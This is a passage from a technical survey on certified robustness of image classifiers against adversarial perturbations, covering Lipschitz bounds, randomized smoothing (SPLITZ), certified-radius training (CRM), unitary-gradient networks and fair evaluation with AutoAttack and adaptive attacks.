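Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute tighter local bounds by considering the layers together instead of multiplying their norms. Their method builds on LipSDP, which uses the fact that the slope of each activation lies within known limits (0 and 1 for ReLU). LipSDP combines these limits with all the weight matrices in one matrix condition. A Lipschitz bound is valid if this condition holds for some set of non-negative multipliers, one per neuron. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem over matrices, finds the smallest bound that meets the condition.

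Solving that program quickly takes too much computation as the network gets deeper. Xu and Sivaranjani split it into one small problem per layer and pass a matrix summarizing the previous layers from each problem to the next. The computation then grows linearly with depth, although choosing the multipliers one layer at a time can give a looser bound than choosing them all together.

The algorithm makes its bound local by limiting the slopes each neuron can have within the ball. Before solving each layer's problem, it bounds how fast every neuron can change with the input. Multiplying this rate by the ball's radius gives a range for the neuron's value, which narrows its possible slopes. A ReLU that stays negative has slope 0, and one that stays positive has slope 1. If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the algorithm merges that layer exactly with the next one. It can therefore benefit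 from linear neurons, unlike Huang and colleagues' bound.

The resulting bounds can be very tight in small balls. On a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product of norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the centre of the ball was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the bound from the most accurate version fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and then approached the gradient norm. The true local constant lies between the gradient norm and the bound, so the bound must have been close to exact once it neared the gradient norm. The bound from a faster version fell similarly only at a radius of 1/125.

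Xu and Sivaranjani also tested a trained MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. On a sample of 20 test images, their local bounds gave an average certified radius 6.14 times as large as the product of norms did. The improvement comes from both locality and a tighter calculation, so a good global bound might achieve part of it.

The method has handled fully connected networks with up to 70 layers, or up to 128 neurons per layer. The random networks had only five inputs, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional networks and the use of these bounds in training to future work.

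### Combining a local bound with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides certificates for much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class that the network outputs most often. A large lead for that class implies a certified ℓ2 radius, whatever the network's Lipschitz constant. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) instead adds the noise partway through the network and uses a local Lipschitz bound for the layers before it.

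Suppose the later layers have a certified radius R around the features they receive, and the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L(γ) within distance γ of the image. Moving the image by less than R/L(γ) then moves the features by less than R, provided that the image stays within γ. The certified radius is therefore

the maximum over γ of min(R/L(γ), γ).

The minimum plays the same role as the cap of 0.5 in the two-input example.

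Zhong and Tandon find γ by binary search or by a faster one-step approximation. The approximation divides R by a constant computed for a slightly different radius, so the certificate is valid only if the implementation still applies the minimum.

The radius for the later layers is

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The value p_A is a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.84 and p_B = 0.16, R is about 0.5. These bounds come from a finite number of noisy samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability below 1. A sound Lipschitz bound for the entire network has no such chance of failure.

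During training, SPLITZ penalizes the local Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers, which typically keeps it below 1 and so makes the certified radius in the image larger than R. Splitting after the first layer was enough to outperform earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, so the Lipschitz constant has to be calculated for only a small part of the network.

The table shows certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii. DRT is another smoothing method. Its results and those for ordinary smoothing come from earlier papers.

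| Dataset | Radii | Ordinary smoothing | DRT | SPLITZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 / 1.75 / 2.0 | 67.3 / 46.2 / 32.5 | 83.3 / 69.6 / 48.3 | 80.2 / 71.3 / 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 / 0.75 / 1.0 | 43.0 / 32.0 / 22.0 | 60.2 / 50.5 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 53.4 / 43.2 |
| ImageNet | 1.5 / 2.0 / 3.0 | 29.0 / 19.0 / 12.0 | 39.8 / 30.4 / 23.2 | 38.6 / 31.2 / 23.9 |

SPLITZ clearly outperforms DRT on CIFAR-10 and at the largest radius on MNIST. On ImageNet the two differ by at most 1.2 points, so smoothing seems to account for most of the result there.

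At these radii, smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than the deterministic methods covered so far. SPLITZ certified 38.6% at radius 1.5, while the largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% at radius 1. But smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic, and it takes much more computation, with thousands of network evaluations per prediction according to Bai and colleagues. SPLITZ can reuse the output of the layers before the split for every noisy sample, but when the split comes after the first layer, it still runs almost the whole network for each sample.

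## Certified training that enlarges the distance to the boundary

DyART and similar methods concentrate their penalty on images that an attacker can reach. But they locate the boundary by search, which can miss a closer boundary point, so they provide no certificate. The local bounds in the previous section support certificates but make training much slower. Fazlyab and colleagues' certified radius maximization (CRM) keeps the boundary weighting and replaces the search with a sound lower bound on the input margin. This bound uses global Lipschitz constants, which need computing once per batch instead of once per image.

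### The certified radius as a training penalty

For an image x with label y, the certified radius is

R(x) = min over i ≠ y of [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] / L_yi,

where z_i is the logit of class i and L_yi is a sound bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the difference between the logits of y and i. This is the ratio from the first section, with a separate constant for each pair of classes.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and its two rivals have logits of 4 and 3. If the pairwise constants are 2 for the first rival and 8 for the second, the ratios of logit margin to constant are 1/2 = 0.5 and 2/8 = 0.25. The certified radius is the smaller ratio, 0.25, which comes from the lower-scoring rival. A single constant covering both pairs would have to be at least 8, so dividing the smallest margin, 1, by it would give a radius of at most 0.125.

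The gradient of a minimum depends on just one rival, and it jumps when another rival takes over. CRM therefore trains with a smooth version,

R_t(x) = −(1/t) · log of the sum of exp(−t · [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] / L_yi) over all i ≠ y.

With K classes, R_t lies between R − log(K − 1)/t and R. In the example, t = 5 gives R_t ≈ 0.20, and about 78% of the gradient goes to the ratio of 0.25 and the rest to the ratio of 0.5. Certification after training uses the exact minimum, so the smoothing does not shrink the certificates.

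The training loss for one image is

cross-entropy(x, y) + λ · g(R_t(x)),

where g is a decreasing function, so a small radius costs more than a large one. The second term applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly, since R is a distance to the boundary only for them. Cross-entropy alone has to bring the other images to the correct side. Training starts with a short phase without the penalty (one epoch on MNIST and ten on the other datasets), because networks penalized from the start trained poorly or not at all.

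In the experiments, g(R_t) was −R_t for images with a certified radius of at most r₀ and zero for all others. The cutoff r₀ was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, about 1.4 times the radius used for certification. Every image below the cutoff had the same weight, as in MMA training, so the boundary weighting came entirely from the cutoff. Fazlyab and colleagues also considered strictly convex costs, such as DyART's exponential, which give the most vulnerable images extra weight, but measured no significant improvement.

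Training can lower the penalty by increasing the logit differences or reducing the pairwise constants. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither R nor R_t, so rescaling the outputs does not lower the penalty.

### A tighter global bound

If the bounds L_yi are far too large, the penalty flattens the network much more than robustness requires. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore developed a tighter bound than the product of the layers' norms. They derived it using the loop transformation, a technique from control theory that splits each activation function into a linear part and a remainder.

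For ReLU the split is simple, because ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. A network with one hidden layer can then be written as

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = ½ W₂W₁x + ½ W₂|W₁x|.

(Biases do not affect the argument.) The first part is linear and has Lipschitz constant ½‖W₂W₁‖. Taking absolute values cannot increase the distance between two vectors, so the second part has a constant of at most ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖. The constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants, which gives

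Lip ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖.

Since ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖, this bound never exceeds the product of norms. The improvement comes from using the fact that ReLU's slope is never negative. The product would be just as large for an activation whose slope ranged from −1 to 1. For an activation with slopes between α and β, the linear part has slope (α + β)/2 and the remainder has slopes of at most (β − α)/2 in absolute value.

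The mismatched layers from the section on global constraints show the gain. Let

W₁ = [[10, 0], [0, 1]] and W₂ = [[1, 0], [0, 10]].

Both matrices have norm 10, so the product of norms is 100. But W₂W₁ is ten times the identity matrix and has norm 10, so the new bound is ½ · 10 + ½ · 100 = 55. The true constant is 10. With one hidden layer, the new bound is always at least half the product of norms, because its second term equals that amount.

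Deeper networks can gain more. With three matrices and two ReLU layers, the bound is

¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖·‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖).

This bound averages over all the ways of grouping neighbouring matrices before taking norms. If W₃ is a copy of W₁, the four terms are 100, 100, 100 and 1,000, so the bound is 325, compared with 1,000 for the product of norms and 100 for the true constant. In general, k layers of ReLU can reduce the bound by a factor of up to 2ᵏ.

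Power iteration finds the norm of W₃W₂W₁ by passing a vector forward through the three layers and then backward, so training never has to multiply the matrices together. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but a GPU can pass many vectors through a layer at once, which keeps the running time roughly proportional to depth.

With ten classes, computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair adds little work. The difference between two logits is the output of the same network with its last weight matrix replaced by a single row, the difference between the two classes' rows. The norm of a single row is its Euclidean length, so the terms that involve the last layer need no power iteration. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes, but Tiny-ImageNet has 19,900, so there Fazlyab and colleagues applied the new bound only to the layers before the last and multiplied the result by the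 length of each row difference.

### How much each refinement contributes

The table shows average constants for networks trained with CRM. The first two columns use √2 times a bound for the whole logit vector, the third adds the constants of the two logits, and the last bounds each logit difference directly.

| Dataset | Product of norms, whole network | New bound, whole network | New bound, sum of two logits | New bound, pairwise |
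|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,759.6 | 419.8 | 212.7 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 139.8 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057.0 | 60.4 | 14.8 | 9.5 |

On MNIST the constant falls by a factor of 43, with the tighter calculation and the pairwise constants each contributing a factor of about 6.6. The same network's certified radii grow accordingly. The product of norms gave barely 1% of the MNIST test images a certified radius of 1.58, even with pairwise constants.

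These ratios partly reflect the training, which kept the new bound small but did not constrain the product of norms. When Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with the product of norms instead, the two bounds were nearly equal. Comparing networks trained with different bounds is therefore more informative. The next table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Constant in the penalty | New bound, clean / certified | Product of norms, clean / certified |
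|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 74.8 / 64.2 | 62.3 / 54.7 |
| Sum of two logits | 64.7 / 56.5 | 58.5 / 50.3 |
| Whole network | 74.0 / 63.2 | 61.6 / 53.8 |

The tighter calculation raised the pairwise version's clean accuracy by 12.5 points and its certified accuracy by 9.5 points. Pairwise constants raised each measure by only about one point over the whole-network constant, although they had a large effect on MNIST's averages. The middle row is hard to explain, because the sum of two logit constants was tighter than the whole-network constant in the previous table but gave much worse results here. Each entry comes from one random seed, and settings tuned for one version may have suited another badly.

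Compared with the exact minimum, the smooth minimum raised certified accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Training with the exact minimum, using an exponential cost that suited it better, gave 78.3% clean and 62.6% certified accuracy.

### Gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10, losses on Tiny-ImageNet

Fazlyab and colleagues compared CRM with published results at the usual ℓ2 radii. For each dataset, the table shows the baseline with the highest certified accuracy. AOL is a 1-Lipschitz network with almost orthogonal layers, and the local bound is the method of Huang and colleagues.

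| Dataset | Radius | CRM, clean / certified | Best baseline | Baseline, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 96.27 / 63.37 | Local bound | 96.3 / 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 74.82 / 64.16 | AOL, medium size | 71.1 / 63.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 23.97 / 17.98 | Local bound with MaxMin | 36.9 / 23.4 |

The 7.6-point gain on MNIST compares networks with the same architecture. But GloRo had already certified 63% on a different network in its original experiments, so CRM's result was not clearly a new high. The result may also be partly due to luck, since a run with the same settings reached 61.98% in the paper's sensitivity tests.

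On CIFAR-10, CRM certified slightly more images than a much larger AOL network and had 3.7 points more clean accuracy. It also gained 4.1 points of clean accuracy and 9.9 points of certified accuracy over Huang and colleagues' ReLU network, a more informative comparison because the two networks have the same layers. A well-calculated global bound can therefore beat a local one, at least when the local one still multiplies the norms of the separate layers. The local method with MaxMin had 2.6 points more clean accuracy than CRM but 3.5 points less certified accuracy.

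On Tiny-ImageNet, CRM's certified accuracy was 5.4 points below the best baseline, and its clean accuracy was the lowest of all the methods in the paper's table, although the text describes these results as on par with the state of the art. The looser treatment of the last layer may be partly responsible. The results also changed abruptly with the penalty weight λ. At λ = 100, the network reached 41.2% clean accuracy and 0% certified accuracy, while at λ = 130 it reached 24.4% clean accuracy and 17.8% certified accuracy.

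CIFAR-10 shows a similar jump:

| λ | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.19 | 73.45 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 82.87 | 73.57 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 74.82 | 72.31 | 64.16 |
| 20 | 72.00 | 69.67 | 62.65 |
| 50 | 67.32 | 64.94 | 59.68 |

If λ is below some threshold, the network trains for clean accuracy as if the penalty were absent. Anyone using CRM should therefore check certified accuracy early in training and raise λ if it stays at zero. Above the threshold, a larger λ lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Raising the cutoff r₀ from 0.2 to 0.5 made the typical certified radius larger, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 66.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 to 61.0%.

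The network with λ = 5 beat the certified one on both clean accuracy and accuracy against PGD, so certified training seems to have lowered clean accuracy by about eight points without making attacks harder. The PGD accuracies may be too high, though, because the attack took only 100 steps of size 0.001. If that size is an ℓ2 length, the attack could move an image by at most 0.1, less than the allowed radius of 0.141. A stronger attack would not affect valid certificates.

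Fazlyab and colleagues list three limitations of CRM: its constants are still global, which can make the certificates too small; it needs manual tuning; and pairwise bounds take a lot of computation for very deep networks or many classes. CRM is local only in where it applies its penalty. Making the constants local too would require a bound that holds within about r₀ of each image, since the penalty ignores larger radii. How much this would help depends on the size of r₀. Xu and Sivaranjani point out that over large regions a local bound is close to the global one, so the global calculation is preferable there because it takes less computation.

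### Later ways of allocating the margin

Losses for 1-Lipschitz networks have adopted much the same weighting. The simplest, which Brau and colleagues' tutorial describes, is the hinge loss

max(0, √2·L·ε − logit margin).

It is zero for an image with a certified radius of at least ε, so it does not push that radius higher. EMMA, a refinement of GloRo, enforces a large margin mainly against the rival class closest to winning, which resembles CRM's minimum over rivals. BRONet, the 2025 network from the section on global constraints, uses a logit-annealing loss, which weakens the push for a larger margin on images that comfortably exceed the target. Even without generated images, BRONet's clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 were both over six points higher than CRM's. BRONet is also larger and uses a different kind of layer, so the loss explains only part of the improvement.

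Many of these losses also have a temperature, and *LiST* (2026) explicitly describes how the temperature affects the Lipschitz constant. This continues Losch and colleagues' argument that scaling the loss correctly matters more than fixing the constant at one.

In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) also use the loop transformation to turn a limit on the global Lipschitz constant into a convex constraint. The underlying matrix inequality covers the whole network and becomes too large for big models, so they replace it with smaller inequalities for the separate layers, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces. They report competitive accuracy with much smaller Lipschitz bounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A matrix inequality can hold on a subspace and fail outside it, so a certificate would still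 require checking the full inequality. Their method also limits the constant for all images alike, whereas CRM emphasizes small radii.

Larger certified radii also help detect attacks. An adversarial example within ε of a correctly classified image is within ε of the decision boundary, so its certified radius cannot exceed ε. A system that refuses every input with a radius of ε or less therefore catches all such attacks, provided the Lipschitz bound is sound. It also refuses some unaltered images, which for the CRM network on CIFAR-10 would include about 14% of the correctly classified ones.

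Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* and use CRM as one of their baselines. For ordinary networks, they replace the global bound with a local estimate. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the allowed radius, but only 62% to 82% of those rejections came with a proof. The false-alarm rate depended heavily on the margins. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered images on an ordinary network and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one.

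### Scores that equal the distance

CRM's certificate is smaller than the true distance to the boundary whenever the score changes more slowly along the way than its Lipschitz constant allows. A signed-distance classifier avoids this gap because its score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proposes a network that approximates a signed-distance classifier.

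In the plane, the score ‖x‖ − 1 is zero on the unit circle. At the point (1.2, 1.6), the score is 1, which is also the distance to the circle. The gradient there is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Subtracting the score times the gradient from the point gives (0.6, 0.8), the nearest boundary point. A signed-distance classifier thus gives the exact robustness radius and the closest adversarial example without a search.

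With more than two classes, the difference between any two scores must equal the signed distance to the boundary between those classes. The certificate is then the highest score minus the second highest, without the division by √2 used in the certificate of a 1-Lipschitz network.

A signed distance has a gradient of length 1 wherever the nearest boundary point is unique. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues prove a partial converse, that a smooth score with a gradient of length 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary equals the signed distance in some region around the boundary. The only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 on the whole space are linear, and a linear classifier performs poorly on photographs. Even the circle's score has no gradient at the centre. Their unitary-gradient network therefore keeps the gradient at length 1 almost everywhere and allows kinks, as ReLU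 networks do.

### Building a unitary-gradient network

Every layer except the last has to preserve the length of the gradient during backpropagation. Orthogonal weight matrices and orthogonal convolutions do this. Among activations that act on each value separately, only those whose slope is always 1 or −1 qualify, which rules out ReLU but allows the absolute value. MaxMin also qualifies. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues found that the absolute value could replace activations that require more computation without a significant loss of accuracy.

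In the last layer, the difference between the rows for any two classes must have length 1. Perpendicular rows of length 1/√2 satisfy this, because the squared length of each difference is ½ + ½ = 1. Perpendicular rows are hard to train with many classes, so an alternative layer starts from unconstrained rows and adjusts them with a few steps of a numerical optimizer so that the differences have length close to 1.

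The first solution also explains the missing √2. Scaling the rows by 1/√2 shrinks the logit margin by the same factor that a 1-Lipschitz network's certificate divides the margin by. Two otherwise identical networks would therefore certify the same radius. A unitary-gradient network can do better only by avoiding layers that shrink the gradient and so make the score change too slowly.

Even if its gradient always has length 1, the score can differ from the distance far from the boundary. Suppose the input is a single number and the boundary is at 0. The score rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0.5 at x = 1.5 and then rises again. Its slope is always 1 or −1, but at x = 1.5 the score is only a third of the true distance. The certificate is still valid, because a score with slopes no steeper than 1 cannot exceed the distance. A deep network with many kinks can have many such dips, and the theorem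 does not establish how far from the boundary the score stays exact.

### Accuracy and scale

In principle, a classifier can meet the requirement without losing accuracy. Any binary classifier has a signed-distance function that assigns the same labels, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that this function is 1-Lipschitz. The paper's title adds a practical condition, that stable classifiers need overparameterization, which means having more parameters than are needed to fit the training data.

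The construction makes it hard to build a network that large. A layer that preserves every gradient cannot have more outputs than inputs, so no layer can be wider than the image, which has 3,072 values on CIFAR-10. Convolutions cannot add channels either, so the network can gain them only by giving up resolution, for example by moving neighbouring pixels into separate channels. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues also left out batch normalization, which generally changes the gradient's length, and residual connections, which are standard in very deep image classifiers. It is unclear whether residual connections can preserve the gradient's length.

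Their convolutions come from the Cayley network, which Huang and colleagues included in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, CRM with ordinary layers and ReLU had about the same clean accuracy as the Cayley network, and its certified accuracy was five points higher. This comparison is only a rough guide to what a unitary-gradient network of that size can achieve, because the Cayley network does not meet all the conditions above.

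Other work has used signed distances for tasks besides labeling photographs. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a network to decide whether an input belongs to a single class. It draws negative examples from a distribution that fills the space around the data and leaves a gap of 2ε. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) represents geometric shapes with a 330,000-parameter network whose inputs are points in space, which have far fewer dimensions than images. Competing methods train on precomputed distances to the surface. An image classifier has no such data because it has to learn its decision boundary.

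## Testing a classifier and comparing methods fairly

Some of the gains in the earlier sections, such as those of MMA training and MART, disappeared under a better attack. In a careful test, the evaluator chooses the norm and ε before training, then measures clean accuracy, then runs AutoAttack, and then runs an attack written for the particular defence. If a sound bound exists, the evaluator also computes certified accuracy and reports how far it lies below the accuracy under attack.

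### Settings and clean accuracy

A tester who picks the perturbation radius ε after training can pick one that favours the new method. DyART, for example, was more robust than TRADES at 8/255 but less robust at 16/255.

Tuning on the test images has a similar effect. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points. If someone tries twenty equally good settings with independent errors, the highest-scoring one will look about 0.9 points better than it is. The real bias is smaller because all the settings share the same test images, but many published gains over a strong baseline are no larger than 0.9 points. Tuning on a held-out part of the training set avoids this bias.

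A robust network's clean accuracy should be compared with that of an ordinary network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) matched 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, both at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The CIFAR-100 gap is 14.0 points when only exact architectural matches are counted. Some of the robust networks were also trained on extra or generated images, so the gap may be larger when both networks use the same data.

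### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images on which all earlier attacks have failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, so a badly chosen step size cannot weaken them. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the network's scores, not its gradients.

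The two PGD versions use different losses because cross-entropy can fail when the logits are large. At a logit margin of 110, the rival class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, so PGD does not change the image. A network can reach such margins just by scaling up its logits. The second loss therefore divides the logit margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, a ratio that scaling does not change.

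*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a public leaderboard with downloadable networks and shows the sequence of attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network labels 46 correctly. PGD with cross-entropy and automatic step sizes changes 19 of those labels, and the version with the second loss changes one of the remaining 27. This leaves 52% robust accuracy, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

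The full test is slow on large networks. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacking 1,000 images on a large ImageNet transformer took 5.4 hours on one H100 processor. The paper proposes a quick screening score that measures how well the edges in an image line up with the places where the loss gradient varies. Without any attack results for calibration, the score ordered 84% of pairs of networks the same way as the attacks did. The score is good enough to decide which networks to test first, but it misorders about one pair in six.

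### Attacks adapted to the defence

Some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. RobustBench therefore accepts only networks that generally have nonzero gradients, predict without randomness and run no optimization loop during prediction. Networks trained with the local penalties in this report usually meet all three conditions, and AutoAttack tends to be reliable for them. RobustBench lists the LLR network's robust accuracy as 52.84%, almost the same as the 52.81% that Qin and colleagues found with their own multi-targeted attack.

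Defences added to a trained network need more careful testing. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of the network that each defence builds on. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WRN-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 |
| MeanSparse on RaWRN-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 |
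| Stable neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their means. The adapted attack runs the real network forward but replaces this suppression with a smooth approximation when it computes gradients. The neural ODE defence adds a block that solves a differential equation, and attackers broke more of its predictions with adversarial images made on the original network. All three defences seemed to improve on the original network under AutoAttack but score below it under the best known attack. Bunzel's table, which ranks by AutoAttack alone, puts MeanSparse first.

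Defenses that use randomness require a different adaptation of the attack. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to each image and then smooths it with an edge-preserving filter. This raised a small network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%. A version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many random draws reduced it to 62.36%, so more than half of the apparent gain was due to the standard attack's difficulty with randomness.

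### Signs of gradient masking

The two-input network with clipped activations from the section on local bounds shows how masking can affect a test. Near the input (0.5, 1), both hidden units are constant (the second stops rising at x₂ = 0.4), so the gradient is zero. PGD started at this input never moves, even if the attacker may change each input by up to 1. Yet lowering x₂ by a little more than 0.75 changes the prediction.

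Random restarts expose the problem. An attack from one random start succeeds 20% of the time, because the start must land below x₂ = 0.4, where the gradient is useful or the prediction is already wrong. With ten starts, the attack succeeds 89% of the time. Such a sharp fall in robust accuracy with more restarts or steps is a sign of masking. A small decline, like that of CURE's wide network, is normal. A stable result does not rule out masking. MART, for example, kept its lead under longer PGD attacks but lost it under AutoAttack.

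Attacks without gradients can also do better than PGD here. Trying random points in the allowed range changes the prediction one time in eight. An attacker who knows the gradients can ignore them, so a gradient attack should never be weaker than one that doesn't use them. On RobustBench, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more run of PGD lowered the robust accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 18.50% to 7.40%. This type of network keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial images from another network, provide the same kind of evidence, as they did for the neural ODE.

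*Auto-ART* (2026), an automated test suite, uses a default threshold of 0.15 for the difference between the results of attacks with and without access to the network's internals. If this means 15 points of accuracy, it is too lenient, because the extra attacks lowered the neural ODE's result by only 7 points and the k-winners-take-all network's by only 11.

A very large radius is useful for testing an attack because the maximum possible robust accuracy is known. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If an attack leaves robust accuracy above 10%, it has failed to find adversarial images that exist. Plotting robust accuracy as ε grows from 0 to 0.5 takes little compute on a few hundred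 images.

A classifier's accuracy is ordinarily lower under a stronger attack, even without gradient masking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an adversarially trained ImageNet transformer with 52.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 49.7% under AutoAttack. The 2.5-point difference justifies reporting AutoAttack accuracy, but does not by itself make the defence suspect.

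### Certified accuracy and undecided images

With certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, we can divide the test images into four groups: certified, undecided, broken by an attack, and wrong without any attack. Undecided images have been neither broken by an attack nor certified. The table gives each group's share of the CIFAR-10 test set in percent. The attack was AutoAttack for the first and last networks and PGD for the middle one.

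| Network | Norm, radius | Certified | Undecided | Broken | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer verifiable network | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 32.24 | 0.40 | 12.09 | 55.27 |
| Huang and colleagues, ReLU, local bound | ℓ2, 36/255 | 54.3 | 10.5 | 5.9 | 29.3 |
| WRN-94-16, top of RobustBench | ℓ∞, 8/255 | None computed | 73.71 | 19.97 | 6.32 |

The five-layer network's robustness is known to within 0.4 points, but the network mislabels more than half of the unaltered images. For the network at the top of the leaderboard, every image that survives the attack is undecided. A large undecided group can result from a loose bound or a weak attack, and running a tighter verifier or a longer attack on those images may show which.

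No attack within the certified radius should change the predicted class of a certified image. Attacking certified images therefore tests the certification code, and a single success within that radius proves an error in the bound, the program or the arithmetic. Attacks exposed the faulty GloRo implementation in this way.

### Converting between norms

Certified results often use an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and attack results an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The numbers look similar, but the ℓ∞ limit applies separately to each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image. If all of them change by 8/255, the ℓ2 length is

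√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

An ℓ2 certificate would need this radius to cover the whole ℓ∞ attack. Conversely, an ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only (36/255)/55.4, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one step of an 8-bit pixel value.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule. For an image with d values, an ℓp certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓq radius of

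min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r.

An ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to 8/255 in ℓ2, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on one value. Meeting one of the usual limits does not guarantee meeting the other. For example, changing a single value by 36/255 satisfies the ℓ2 limit but violates the ℓ∞ limit.

The same ℓ2 radius guarantees a smaller ℓ∞ radius for larger images. A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees about 0.66/255 in ℓ∞. SPLITZ's largest ImageNet radius, 3.0, guarantees only about 2/255.

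Robust accuracy also depends on the threat model, even for otherwise similar networks. On RobustBench, a wide residual network trained on generated images has 84.97% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Another network with the same architecture, from the same paper, has 70.69% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

### Equal networks, equal data and whole curves

Fair comparisons between methods also require the same type of network and the same training data. GAIRAT scores 59.64% on RobustBench, while Xu and colleagues measured 38.16% on the same type of network. The RobustBench version was trained on additional images. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* also trained a network of this type on additional images, but without boundary weighting, and reached 59.53%. Compared with that result, GAIRAT's boundary weighting appears to add 0.1 points.

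Network size matters too. MMA's entry has 41.44% robust accuracy and LLR's has 52.84%, but MMA's network has only about 6 million parameters, roughly a sixth as many as the larger network on which Xu and colleagues tested MMA. On that larger network, MMA was still well behind adversarial training.

Even when two methods use equal networks, comparing a single pair of clean and robust accuracies from each can mislead if one method favours clean accuracy and the other favours robustness. Three CIFAR-100 entries in Croce and colleagues' list show this problem, and the last two combine an accurate network with a robust one.

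| Classifier | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 with generated images | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08 | 41.80 |
| Bai and colleagues' adaptive smoothing | 85.21 | 38.72 |

None of these beats another on both measures. A ranking by robust accuracy puts WRN-70-16 first, although MixedNUTS gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. A fairer comparison varies the setting that controls the trade-off, such as λ, β or the mixing weight, and plots robust against clean accuracy, so that two methods can be compared at the same clean accuracy.

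### How much comes from scale and data

The best network in RobustBench's April 2026 CIFAR-10 table still dates from 2024. The next table compares it with smaller networks and networks trained on less data. The name of each wide residual network (WRN) gives its depth and width factor, which determine its parameter count.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
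| WRN-34-10, TRADES | 46 million | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
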